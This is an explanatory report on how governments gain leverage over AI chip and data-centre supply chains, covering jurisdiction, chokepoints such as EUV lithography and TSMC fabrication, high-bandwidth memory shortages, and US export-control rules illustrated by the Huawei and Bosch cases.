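# Government leverage over geographically concentrated chip and data-centre supply chains

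## What gives a government power over a chip or a data centre?

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors specialised for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models require. Nvidia's graphics processing units are the best-known example. A small number of firms, most of them in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, do the hardest parts of making these chips. The finished chips run in data centres, each of which is in some country's territory. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and several allies have joined it in restricting sales of the machines that make them.

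A government's power over chips and data centres depends on whom the law allows it to give orders to, and on whether the industry has other suppliers for buyers who are refused.

### From design to data centre

Engineers at a designer such as Nvidia, Google or AMD spend a year or longer turning performance targets for an accelerator into a detailed description of a circuit. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate the circuit's logic into a physical layout and to simulate the chip before it is made. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) explains that engineers fit each design to one particular manufacturing process, using data that the factory supplies. A designer therefore cannot simply send the same files to another manufacturer.

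Most chip designers own no factory and rely on a foundry, a firm that makes chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. Its factories, or fabs, build circuits on discs of silicon in hundreds of steps, repeatedly laying down material, printing a pattern on it with light and etching part of it away. Fabs buy their equipment from specialist toolmakers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

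The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds it data quickly. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, three companies make most HBM and ship it to TSMC. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging.

The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. This stage is hard to trace because it involves so many components, but *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that some of the work is done in countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. The last company in the chain is the operator, which runs the data centre or sells its computing power. It installs the racks, cools them and supplies the electricity, about 1,000 watts for each chip at full load.

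### Grounds for jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a government's legal authority to make and enforce rules over a person, firm, thing or activity. American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a 2018 summary of the accepted grounds for jurisdiction. *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026) applies the Restatement to export controls.

The most familiar ground for regulation is territory. A state may regulate what happens on its own soil, so the Netherlands may regulate ASML's Dutch factories and Taiwan may regulate TSMC's Taiwanese ones. Another ground is nationality, which lets a state give orders to its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Washington can therefore instruct an American cloud company about a data centre in Chile. A state may also regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial, direct and reasonably foreseeable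 effect at home. Finally, the "protective principle" covers foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens the state's security or another of its basic interests, with spying and counterfeiting the currency as the textbook cases. A jurisdictional hook is the fact that brings a case under one of these grounds, such as a factory's address or a company's nationality.

Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad because American technology, software or equipment helped to make them, although the origin of technology is not one of the listed grounds for jurisdiction. It defends this claim on national security grounds, which in legal terms means the protective principle. Voetelink argues in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* that international law permits such rules only where there is a genuine connection between the state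 and what it regulates. The legal commentary *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* goes further, arguing that applying the rule to foreign companies abroad appears to violate customary international law.

The strength of the objection depends on the product. Teter mainly objects to the part of the rule that covers almost anything sold to a blacklisted buyer, in principle even a robot vacuum cleaner. Where Washington has identified a specific item as a security risk, as it has with advanced AI chips, Teter expects international law to defer to that judgement. The American claim is therefore stronger for AI chips than for most of the goods it covers. Those who disagree have little recourse either way, since Teter finds no international court that could both hear the complaint and enforce a judgement against the United States.

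Several governments can have a valid claim at the same time. For example, a Japanese company might operate a data centre outside Nairobi where a German firm rents computing power to train a model.

- Kenya has jurisdiction because the building stands on its territory. It can inspect the site, tax it or close it.
- Japan has jurisdiction over the operator, as a Japanese company, and could order it to drop a customer.
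- Germany has jurisdiction over the customer and could forbid it to train that kind of model anywhere in the world.

None of these claims cancels the others, even if the orders conflict. The United States may add a fourth claim if the racks hold chips that TSMC made with American tools, though the legal basis for that claim is disputed.

### Authority, enforcement and leverage

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of data centres outside the United States, notes that whether a legal claim gives a government control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

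Territory limits a government's power to enforce laws far more than its authority to make them. Japanese police cannot search a data centre in Nairobi without Kenya's consent. But the Japanese government can fine the operator at home, seize its Japanese assets or prosecute its directors. These measures work as long as the company has more to lose in Japan than to gain in Kenya.

For the same reason, a disputed rule can still be effective. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate over hard drives sold to the Chinese company Huawei. Seagate's parent company is incorporated in Ireland, and the factory involved was in Singapore. Teter considers the security rationale absurd in such a case. But Seagate has large operations in the United States, and firms with such operations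 can hardly ignore BIS, whereas a small trading company with no American assets can. BIS also cannot punish sales it doesn't know about.

Leverage is the ability to change what others do by withholding something they cannot soon replace. Kenya has full authority over the imagined data centre and could shut it within a day, but the German firm would probably rent the same computing power somewhere else. The Netherlands has authority over only one company that matters here, but that company is the only seller of EUV machines. By blocking a sale, the Dutch government can hold back a chipmaker in a country where it has no authority.

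### Export licences

A government usually makes such a refusal by denying an export licence, which is permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. (A technology licence, by which one company lets another use its inventions, is unrelated.) The government publishes a list of controlled items. A firm that wants to ship one of them to a restricted destination must apply for a licence, and the authority grants it, refuses it or attaches conditions.

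Export controls can also depend on who the buyer is. Most ordinary goods can leave the United States without a licence, but BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without one. For some of those organisations, the requirement also covers goods that are otherwise unrestricted.

American rules can also apply after the first export. *General Prohibition No. 3*, a BIS guidance document, applies the licence requirement to exports, re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within one foreign country. A server that reached its first buyer lawfully may therefore need a new licence before that buyer resells it, though whether anyone applies for one depends on enforcement.

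### What makes a chokepoint

Refusing a licence does little harm to a buyer who can order from someone else. It stops or slows the buyer only at a chokepoint, a step with very few suppliers. Wilse-Samson's *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* sets four conditions for a chokepoint: production sits with a few firms or in a few places, substitutes are technically difficult, important industries depend on the product, and new capacity takes years to build. The United States buys most of its coffee and bananas abroad, but no exporter could coerce it by withholding them, because other sellers exist and no vital industry would stop. Advanced chips are harder to replace, partly because, by 2021 estimates, a new leading-edge fab costs $15–20 billion and takes three to five years to build and test.

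Even then, some government must be able and willing to use the position. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, observes that the United States was at the centre of world capital markets long before it made much use of financial sanctions. Treasury officials at first resisted the idea as counterproductive, and were later surprised by how strong the sanctions were.

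Economists usually measure the first part of the test with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. US competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index along the AI supply chain and found that it rises steeply from the services customers see to the inputs behind them. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and leading-edge lithography the full 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by each score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which is about seven for cloud computing, just over two for memory and one for lithography. On these figures, a cloud provider is much easier to replace than a lithography supplier.

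The index is a limited guide to state power because it counts firms, while a government's position depends on how many of those firms it can command. For example, two of the three big memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The index also doesn't measure how long a replacement would take.

Akimitsu also distinguishes the threat of a higher price from the threat of no supply. Suppose an input makes up 1% of a product's cost. If the input's price doubles, the product costs about 1% more, which most buyers would hardly notice. If the input disappears and nothing can replace it, the product can't be made. States that hold chokepoints therefore exert pressure by granting and refusing licences, and the input's price matters much less.

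### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the best-known theory of how such dependence turns into power. It describes the world economy as a set of networks, in which banks, firms or computers are the nodes and the dealings between them are the ties. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most connections, because doing so is cheaper or more useful, and over time most traffic runs through a few hubs. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with jurisdiction over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

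A government needs both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that can use that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman's two main cases show how much the second condition matters. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment instructions between some 11,000 financial institutions. Acting together, the United States and its European allies could both obtain information from SWIFT and have banks cut off from it. The United States could also compel the companies at the centre of the internet to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to exclude another country.

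Dependence on a network is also harder to escape than dependence on one trading partner. As Drezner points out, a country that relies too heavily on one seller can look for another, but it has few alternatives to a network that everybody uses.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips awkwardly because they built it on flows of money and data and mentioned supply chains only in passing. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* (2022), a conference paper on the American campaign against Huawei, argues that a map of the network cannot show how long a chokepoint in physical goods will last. That depends on how particular suppliers and customers are tied together and on the companies' commercial interests, which the controls themselves change. A related criticism is that the theory took the shape of the network as given.

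The theory's defenders have partly conceded the second point. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, record that Farrell and Newman, writing with Drezner in 2021, accepted that networks change, since companies and other governments start to rearrange their dealings around a hub once a state exploits it. Beaumier and Cartwright also show that network analysis can work for physical goods if it treats the chip industry as four connected networks, for design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. The United States is central only in design. It accounted for 13% of world trade in assembled chips in 2019, but its hold on design let it cut Huawei off from advanced chips that other countries made.

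This explains where American leverage comes from better than how long it will last, which Beaumier and Cartwright deliberately set aside. Drezner offers only a rule of thumb that technologies requiring very large fixed investments are harder to displace. Leading-edge fabs and EUV machines are among the clearest examples in industry, but the rule gives no time frame.

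## Where is each step done, and who could replace the supplier?

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) publish an online map of chip production called the Supply Chain Explorer. It shows which countries' companies sell the main tools, materials and software used to make advanced chips, and their market shares. In the first edition, American companies held 96% of the market for EDA software and 52% of the market for core intellectual property, the ready-made circuit blocks that designers license and build into their own chips. Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, held another 43%.

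These shares date from 2019, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, although Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* dates them to about 2021. The Observatory's second edition, introduced in July 2025, uses 2024 figures for most inputs and adds the shares of individual companies. Some inputs still rest on figures from 2019 or 2022, according to the documentation for the *Supply Chain Explorer*.

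*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) put the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens in EDA software at over 85% in May 2026. The earlier 96% was a national total, while the newer figure adds up three companies, one of which has a German parent, so the difference does not show an American decline.

The changes in chipmaking tools are easier to follow, because CSET compared 2019 with 2024 directly. The Dutch share of lithography rose by 11 percentage points to 79%, while Japan's fell by roughly the same amount. The American share of tools for advanced packaging rose by 28 points to 65%. Chinese toolmakers gained share in six categories, but hardly any in lithography.

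### Chipmaking tools

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, but it relies on work done in several countries. It assembles the machines in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide the light, and Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source. ASML needs both to finish a machine. The Dutch, German and US governments could therefore each stop production, because each has jurisdiction over the work done in its country.

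Chipmakers that cannot buy EUV machines can fall back on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which prints coarser patterns. The most capable DUV machines are called immersion scanners. ASML held 91% of that market in the Explorer's first edition and Nikon of Japan held the other 9%, so a Dutch refusal works fully only if Japan refuses too. DUV machines can also do some of the work of EUV ones. As Lin notes, press reports credit them with enabling SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make the 7-nanometre chips in Huawei's phones. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means a newer one.)

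Fabs also need deposition tools, which lay down thin films, and etching tools. No single company dominates either market. According to CSET, American companies held 61% of the deposition market in 2024 and 59% of the market for dry etching, which advanced chips need. Japanese companies held 15% and 29%. Together, the two countries supplied about three-quarters of deposition tools and nearly nine-tenths of dry etching tools, but if either country alone refused to sell, buyers would still have other suppliers.

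Buyers have less choice in some of the narrower markets within these totals. American companies held 86% of the physical vapour deposition market in 2024. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time, Chinese companies held less than 1%. An advanced fab also needs dry etching tools for both conducting and insulating materials. In the older data, American companies made 84% of the tools for conducting materials, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, made 60% of those for insulating materials.

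Japan has a stronger position in resist processing tools. These machines coat the silicon with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, before a lithography machine can print on it. Two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Screen, held 96% of the market in the first edition's figures. Companies in Germany, South Korea and China make only less advanced versions.

All these national shares count a company under the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever its factories are. Customs statistics are based on where goods are shipped from, so the two can differ. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia and Singapore passed those from the United States in 2025. Direct imports from the United States fell to an eight-year low, yet American companies remained a vital source of advanced tools.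 Customs figures alone would therefore overstate the decline in American influence, because direct imports fell partly as a result of American companies shipping from other countries.

### Fabrication and packaging

TSMC had 75% of the world foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6% and SMIC 5%. Counterpoint put TSMC's second-quarter share at 73%, close to another research firm's figure of 72.5%, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Some analysts report much lower shares because they define the market more broadly. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a market that also includes companies making chips of their own design.

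These figures all include simple chips for cars and household appliances as well as the chips that matter for AI. TSMC makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and Samsung and Intel are the only other producers. Samsung is a weaker alternative than its size suggests. Counterpoint reports that it still needs to improve the yield (the proportion of chips that work) of its newest process to win advanced orders.

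The share of foundry production located in Taiwan is harder to establish. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market at more than 78%. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance, but the number is plausible. Counterpoint puts the combined second-quarter share of TSMC and its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC at 77%. The similar figures suggest that Tung is counting Taiwanese companies' production, including at their overseas factories. For the newest chips, counting by company or by location makes little difference, because TSMC still makes nearly all of its 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan.

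TSMC has begun to make advanced chips outside Taiwan. Its first Arizona fab is in mass production and the second should follow in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that by July 2026 the Arizona site was making processors for Nvidia's GB300, which were then flown to Taiwan for packaging. They were still packaged there in December 2026, when TSMC did all of its advanced packaging in Asia.

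Most leading accelerators use TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging, which sets the processor and its memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. TSMC plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona, but according to a report that TrendForce summarised, apparently in 2025, the first was expected to use a different technique and CoWoS was expected to stay in Taiwan.

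An American supplier, GlobalFoundries, will make one part of CoWoS, the interposer, in New York State under a five-year agreement described in Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. Volume production is due to start in the first half of 2028. The agreement does not cover attaching the chips, mounting the assembly or testing it. An Arizona-made accelerator will therefore probably depend on Taiwan until 2028 or later, unless its designer uses Intel, TSMC's main rival in packaging.

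### Memory and shortages

In the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, Samsung 33% and Micron, an American company, 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) A year earlier the split was 64%, 15% and 21%.

The market became less concentrated over that year by the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which fell from about 4,760 to about 3,910. But Samsung took share from Micron as well as from SK Hynix, so the two South Korean companies' combined share rose from 79% to 83%. Buyers gained a stronger second supplier, and the South Korean government gained jurisdiction over more of the supply.

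Memory has also been in short supply, which affects leverage in ways that market shares do not show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how much of each component went to the four leading American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD). Packaging was scarce in late 2024 and early 2025, and the four took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share fell to 80–85% after TSMC expanded. Memory then ran short, and the four took almost all of the supply in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

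The processors themselves were easier to get. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so the designers could get more by outbidding phone makers. This is becoming harder as accelerators move to the 3-nanometre process. TSMC has raised its target for that process to 165,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked in December 2026 that he had no more to share.

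A shortage, unlike a chokepoint, can occur even when there are many suppliers, and it ends once they have built enough capacity to meet demand. While it lasts, it strengthens whoever controls the supply. A buyer refused by one of the three memory makers cannot turn to the other two if both have sold everything they can make, and the seller loses little by refusing because another customer is waiting.

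China's experience with memory fits this account. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung sold Chinese customers about 7 million stacks, worth some $1.4 billion, in December 2024 alone. New American controls then closed most of that market, and American designers bought the memory that Chinese designers no longer could. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collection, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. Because Nvidia's output is growing quickly, the ratio could fall even if Huawei does not make fewer chips.

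The Chinese company CXMT could eventually become an alternative supplier of high-bandwidth memory. Its share of the wider market for working memory rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but Counterpoint does not yet list it as a supplier of high-bandwidth memory.

### Computing capacity by country

Finished chips are also concentrated, mostly in the United States. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* gives the United States about three-quarters of the computing power in its dataset and China 15%. These are the most recent country shares available, but they are weak evidence for today's distribution because the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025. Capacity has also been growing more than threefold a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

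Newer data on individual sites also show a strong American lead. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest by power are all in the United States and account for more than a quarter of that total. The biggest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts. Texas has 15 of the sites, and the Malaysian state of Johor has two. The list is incomplete, and satellite images and building permits may reveal more about American sites than about Chinese ones.

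China's share looks smaller when computing power is counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a third of the share that the earlier dataset gave to sites in China. The lower figure is probably the better guide to scale, because it is more recent and is based on total chip sales. But it leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

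Europe's position is weak by either measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of AI computing power at 5%, compared with about 25% of world output.

### Which steps are chokepoints?

The table ranks the steps from the strongest chokepoint to the weakest for a country that wants to produce its own accelerators. The AI industry depends on every step, so the ranking is based on Wilse-Samson's other conditions for a chokepoint: few suppliers, difficult substitution and slow replacement. Analysts rarely estimate replacement times, so the last column gives only rough indications from recent projects and market trends.

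| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | Nearest substitute | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100%, 2026 | DUV machines, for less advanced chips | Unknown; no second seller |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Over 90%, December 2026 (Mint) | Samsung, Intel | Three to five years for a fab; longer for a newcomer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18%, mid-2026 (Counterpoint Research) | Each other, but all have sold out | Shortage expected through 2027 |
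| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | No reliable figure | Intel | About a year for TSMC to expand; longer for others |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | 91%, 9%, 2019 data (Lin) | Each other | Unknown |
| Resist processing | Tokyo Electron, Screen (Japan) | 96%, 2019 data (Lin) | Less advanced German, South Korean and Chinese tools | Unknown |
| Deposition and dry etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron | US and Japan: 76% and 88%, 2024 (CSET) | Chinese tools | More than five years at the recent pace |
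| EDA software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens (Germany) | Over 85%, May 2026 (Kundojjala and colleagues) | Existing copies, Chinese programs | Unknown |
| Core intellectual property | Arm (UK); US firms | UK 43%, US 52%, 2019 data (Lin) | In-house designs | Unknown |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US) | Nvidia over 60% of AI computing power, 2026 (Stanford HAI) | Huawei and other designers | A year or longer for each design |
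| AI data centres | US sites | About 75%, March 2025 (Epoch AI) | Sites in any country with chips and power | Several years for large sites |

EUV lithography comes first because it has only one supplier and TSMC could not make leading-edge chips without it. But a refusal by TSMC would cause harm sooner, because a designer that loses its foundry has no new chips once its stocks run out, while a fab that loses access to new machines can keep running the ones it has.

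Memory ranks above packaging here because TSMC relieved the packaging shortage within about a year, while the memory makers will probably stay short of capacity for much longer. The order is debatable, since packaging depends on one company and memory on three. Packaging would rank higher if the concern were an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan.

Which suppliers matter also depends on what the buyer plans to do. A country that only wants to buy finished accelerators does not need an EUV machine, but the four leading designers are all American, and Huawei makes too few accelerators to replace them.

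A high share in chip design gives a government less leverage over a country building its own industry than a high share in lithography does, even though the American share of EDA software was 96% and the Dutch share of all lithography is only 79%. Lin attributes this to software and intellectual property being easier to transfer and use than physical equipment. A company can copy a design program at almost no cost and send it abroad without going through customs. It can also keep using the version it has, lawfully or not, after the supplier stops selling to it. An EUV lithography machine is the size of a bus and costs about $150 million. Each one adds a limited amount of capacity, so a chipmaker that wants to expand has to buy another.

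Skills are more widespread in design too. Lin notes that China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries have meaningful shares of the market for designing logic chips, despite depending on American software. Control over design still gives some leverage, because each new manufacturing process requires updated software and data from the foundry. A designer cut off from both can keep working but falls further behind with each generation.

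American power over Huawei rested on design, but it took effect through manufacturing. Huawei could still design chips after the United States acted. It lost its supply because foreign factories that used American software and tools stopped taking its orders.

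## How does the United States control chip work done in other countries?

The foundries that cut off Huawei were outside the United States, and the chips they made for it did not have to pass through the country. They stopped supplying Huawei because of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Under these regulations, a foreign company needs a US licence if its product falls under US jurisdiction and the destination, recipient or intended use is restricted.

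### Which products fall under American rules

Products made in the United States remain subject to US export regulations when they are resold abroad, and so do software and technical knowledge. A company can export software or knowledge without shipping anything. According to SEMI (2026), the trade association of the chip equipment industry, giving someone abroad access to controlled technology on a shared drive is an export. Disclosing that technology to a foreign employee inside the United States is a "deemed export".

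Export-control cases raise few questions about jurisdiction when the software involved is American. Cadence, one of the American companies that dominate chip-design software, agreed in 2025 to penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), one of its Chinese customers was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Because the software was American, BIS had to show only that Cadence had reason to know who the customer was.

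The de minimis rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. It depends on the value of the controlled US content as a share of the whole product's value, and the usual threshold is 25%. Content counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence for the same destination, so ordinary American screws and cables usually don't count towards the threshold.

Suppose a company in Singapore builds a machine worth 100, of which 20 is controlled US content. That 20% share is below a 25% threshold, so the company needs no US licence on this ground. For some products and uses, however, BIS sets the threshold at 0%. US export controls would then cover the machine even if its controlled US content were worth only 1. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a recent example in which a company cannot use the de minimis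 allowance if it knows that a foreign-made server with controlled US chips is going to a prohibited data centre.

If the Singaporean company removed every American part, its machine could still fall under the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a product was made, whatever it contains. There are several such rules, each covering different goods and buyers, but they share a basic design. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* describes two ways a foreign item can qualify. The item may be produced directly using specified American technology or software, or it may come from a factory that was itself produced that way or has a "major component" that was.

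The rule applies widely largely because of how it defines a major component. A major component is equipment essential to production, and BIS considers any listed equipment essential if a factory uses it at any stage, including inspection and testing. A single machine among the hundreds in a fab can therefore be enough for the rule to apply. Most fabs buy American deposition and etching tools, and some foreign tools also depend on American technology, so hardly any advanced fab could avoid the rule.

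### Destination, recipient and use

A product can fall under US jurisdiction without needing a licence. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the direct product rules apply to specific combinations of item, destination, end user and end use.

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The rules on advanced chips are strictest for Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Group A:5 consists of close partners. The lists change with American foreign policy. In July 2026, for example, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into A:5, citing the country's status as a defence partner and its support for a US military operation.

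The recipient matters because of the Entity List. BIS marks some entries with a numbered footnote, which makes foreign-made goods subject to a particular direct product rule when that organisation is involved. Huawei, for example, has footnote 1. The list generally covers only the organisations it names. In 2025, BIS issued a rule to include companies that those organisations own, but it suspended the rule and has since extended the suspension (PolicyRisk, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, 2026).

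End-use rules cover goods that a company could otherwise sell freely, if it knows that the buyer will use them for a restricted purpose such as making advanced chips. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability of such use, so a seller with good reason for suspicion can't protect itself by not asking.

BIS then decides whether to grant the licence and on what terms, and it can change its policy without any change in the law on jurisdiction. Until January 2026 it normally refused to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced accelerator made in Taiwan, but it now considers applications case by case. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) lists the conditions: the sale must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

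### The rule on US persons

Since October 2022, US regulations have required "US persons" to get a licence for certain activities that support the development or production of advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, American companies, and anyone in the United States. The rule applies even when every tool and material involved is foreign, and it can apply to an American engineer who helps a Chinese fab improve its process without supplying any product.

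This rule has a stronger legal basis than the direct product rule because it rests mainly on nationality. But it could have disrupted allied companies that employ Americans. BIS revised it in October 2023, and a summary published by Mondaq describes an allowance for people working for companies based in the United States or allied countries. An American at a Dutch toolmaker can therefore generally keep working, though the toolmaker's products may still need licences.

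### From Huawei to chipmaking equipment

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and added 46 more of its foreign affiliates that August. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell Huawei anything covered by US export regulations. This reduced Huawei's purchases of American goods but left a large gap, because Huawei designed its own processors and TSMC made them in Taiwan. The American share of the finished chips was below the de minimis rule's threshold, so TSMC could continue to supply them.

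BIS closed the gap in two steps in 2020. A rule in May covered chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs using American equipment. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer, and ended shipments in mid-September, when the grace period ran out. Huawei could still try to buy other companies' standard chips, so in August BIS widened the rule to almost any foreign-made item produced with the specified American technology or equipment, if the seller knew Huawei was a party to the transaction.

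The Huawei rule worked quickly because TSMC could not practically ignore it while complying with the rest of American law. The company needed American tools and software for all its advanced production, and Apple, its largest customer, was American. Its lost sales to Huawei were large, but it could sell the capacity to other customers.

In October 2022 BIS applied the method beyond blacklisted companies to China as a whole, creating one direct product rule for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and another for items going to supercomputers in China. A year later it extended the chip rule to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they take delivery. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the purpose of the extension was to stop companies from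 obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

Two rules issued in December 2024 extended US controls further up the supply chain, to the machines that make chips. One covers a short list of advanced tools going to China or another arms-embargoed destination. The other covers a much longer list of tools, but only when one of 16 specially marked organisations on the Entity List is involved. The same package included the new controls on high-bandwidth memory.

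Both equipment rules cover tools made directly with American technology and tools that contain chips made with it. BIS also told exporters to treat any chip in a tool as a warning sign. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules therefore cover virtually every chipmaking tool in the world, since one chip is enough. Fewer tools need a licence, because the buyer must also be restricted and BIS exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and some other partners.

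As a smaller change in the same package, BIS specified that software keys, the codes that unlock a program or renew the right to use it, fall under the same controls as the software they unlock. An American supplier may therefore need a licence to renew a Chinese designer's old copy of an EDA program. This gives the United States some continuing influence over software that has already left the country, unless the user bypasses the key.

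### The Bosch settlement

In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for selling German products to Huawei. The products were motion and pressure sensors, used in phones and cars, and some automotive security software. They were so ordinary that they were not on any specific control list. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two German subsidiaries made 109 sales, worth $72.4 million, without a licence.

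The link to the United States was indirect. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) explains that nine of the eleven sensor models contained parts that Bosch made in Germany on epitaxy machines, which grow thin crystal layers on silicon. The machines came from a non-American company but were direct products of American technology or software. The other two models contained chips from a non-American manufacturer that used similar equipment. Bosch had tested each release of the software on foreign-made microcontrollers that were also direct products of American technology, and BIS counted the microcontrollers as a major component of the "plant" that produced the software.

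In August 2020 a Bosch compliance employee in Germany told the company's sensor subsidiary that it needed no licence if its products contained less than 25% American content and none of that content was on the relevant lists. The employee had confused the de minimis rule with the direct product rule, under which a sensor's content is irrelevant. The subsidiary relied on the advice for four years. Other employees wrongly concluded that the direct product rule covered only physical goods, not software.

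Suppliers repeatedly warned Bosch. A packaging company wrote in September 2020 that Bosch should assume its equipment triggered the rule. The supplier of the epitaxy machines asked for a signed promise that their output would not go to any company with "a footnote 1 designation". Bosch employees signed several such promises, and some later said they hadn't known the phrase meant Huawei. In 2023 a prospective manufacturer refused to let its chips go to Huawei, citing the Seagate penalty. The head of the subsidiary concluded that the manufacturer was an unsuitable supplier.

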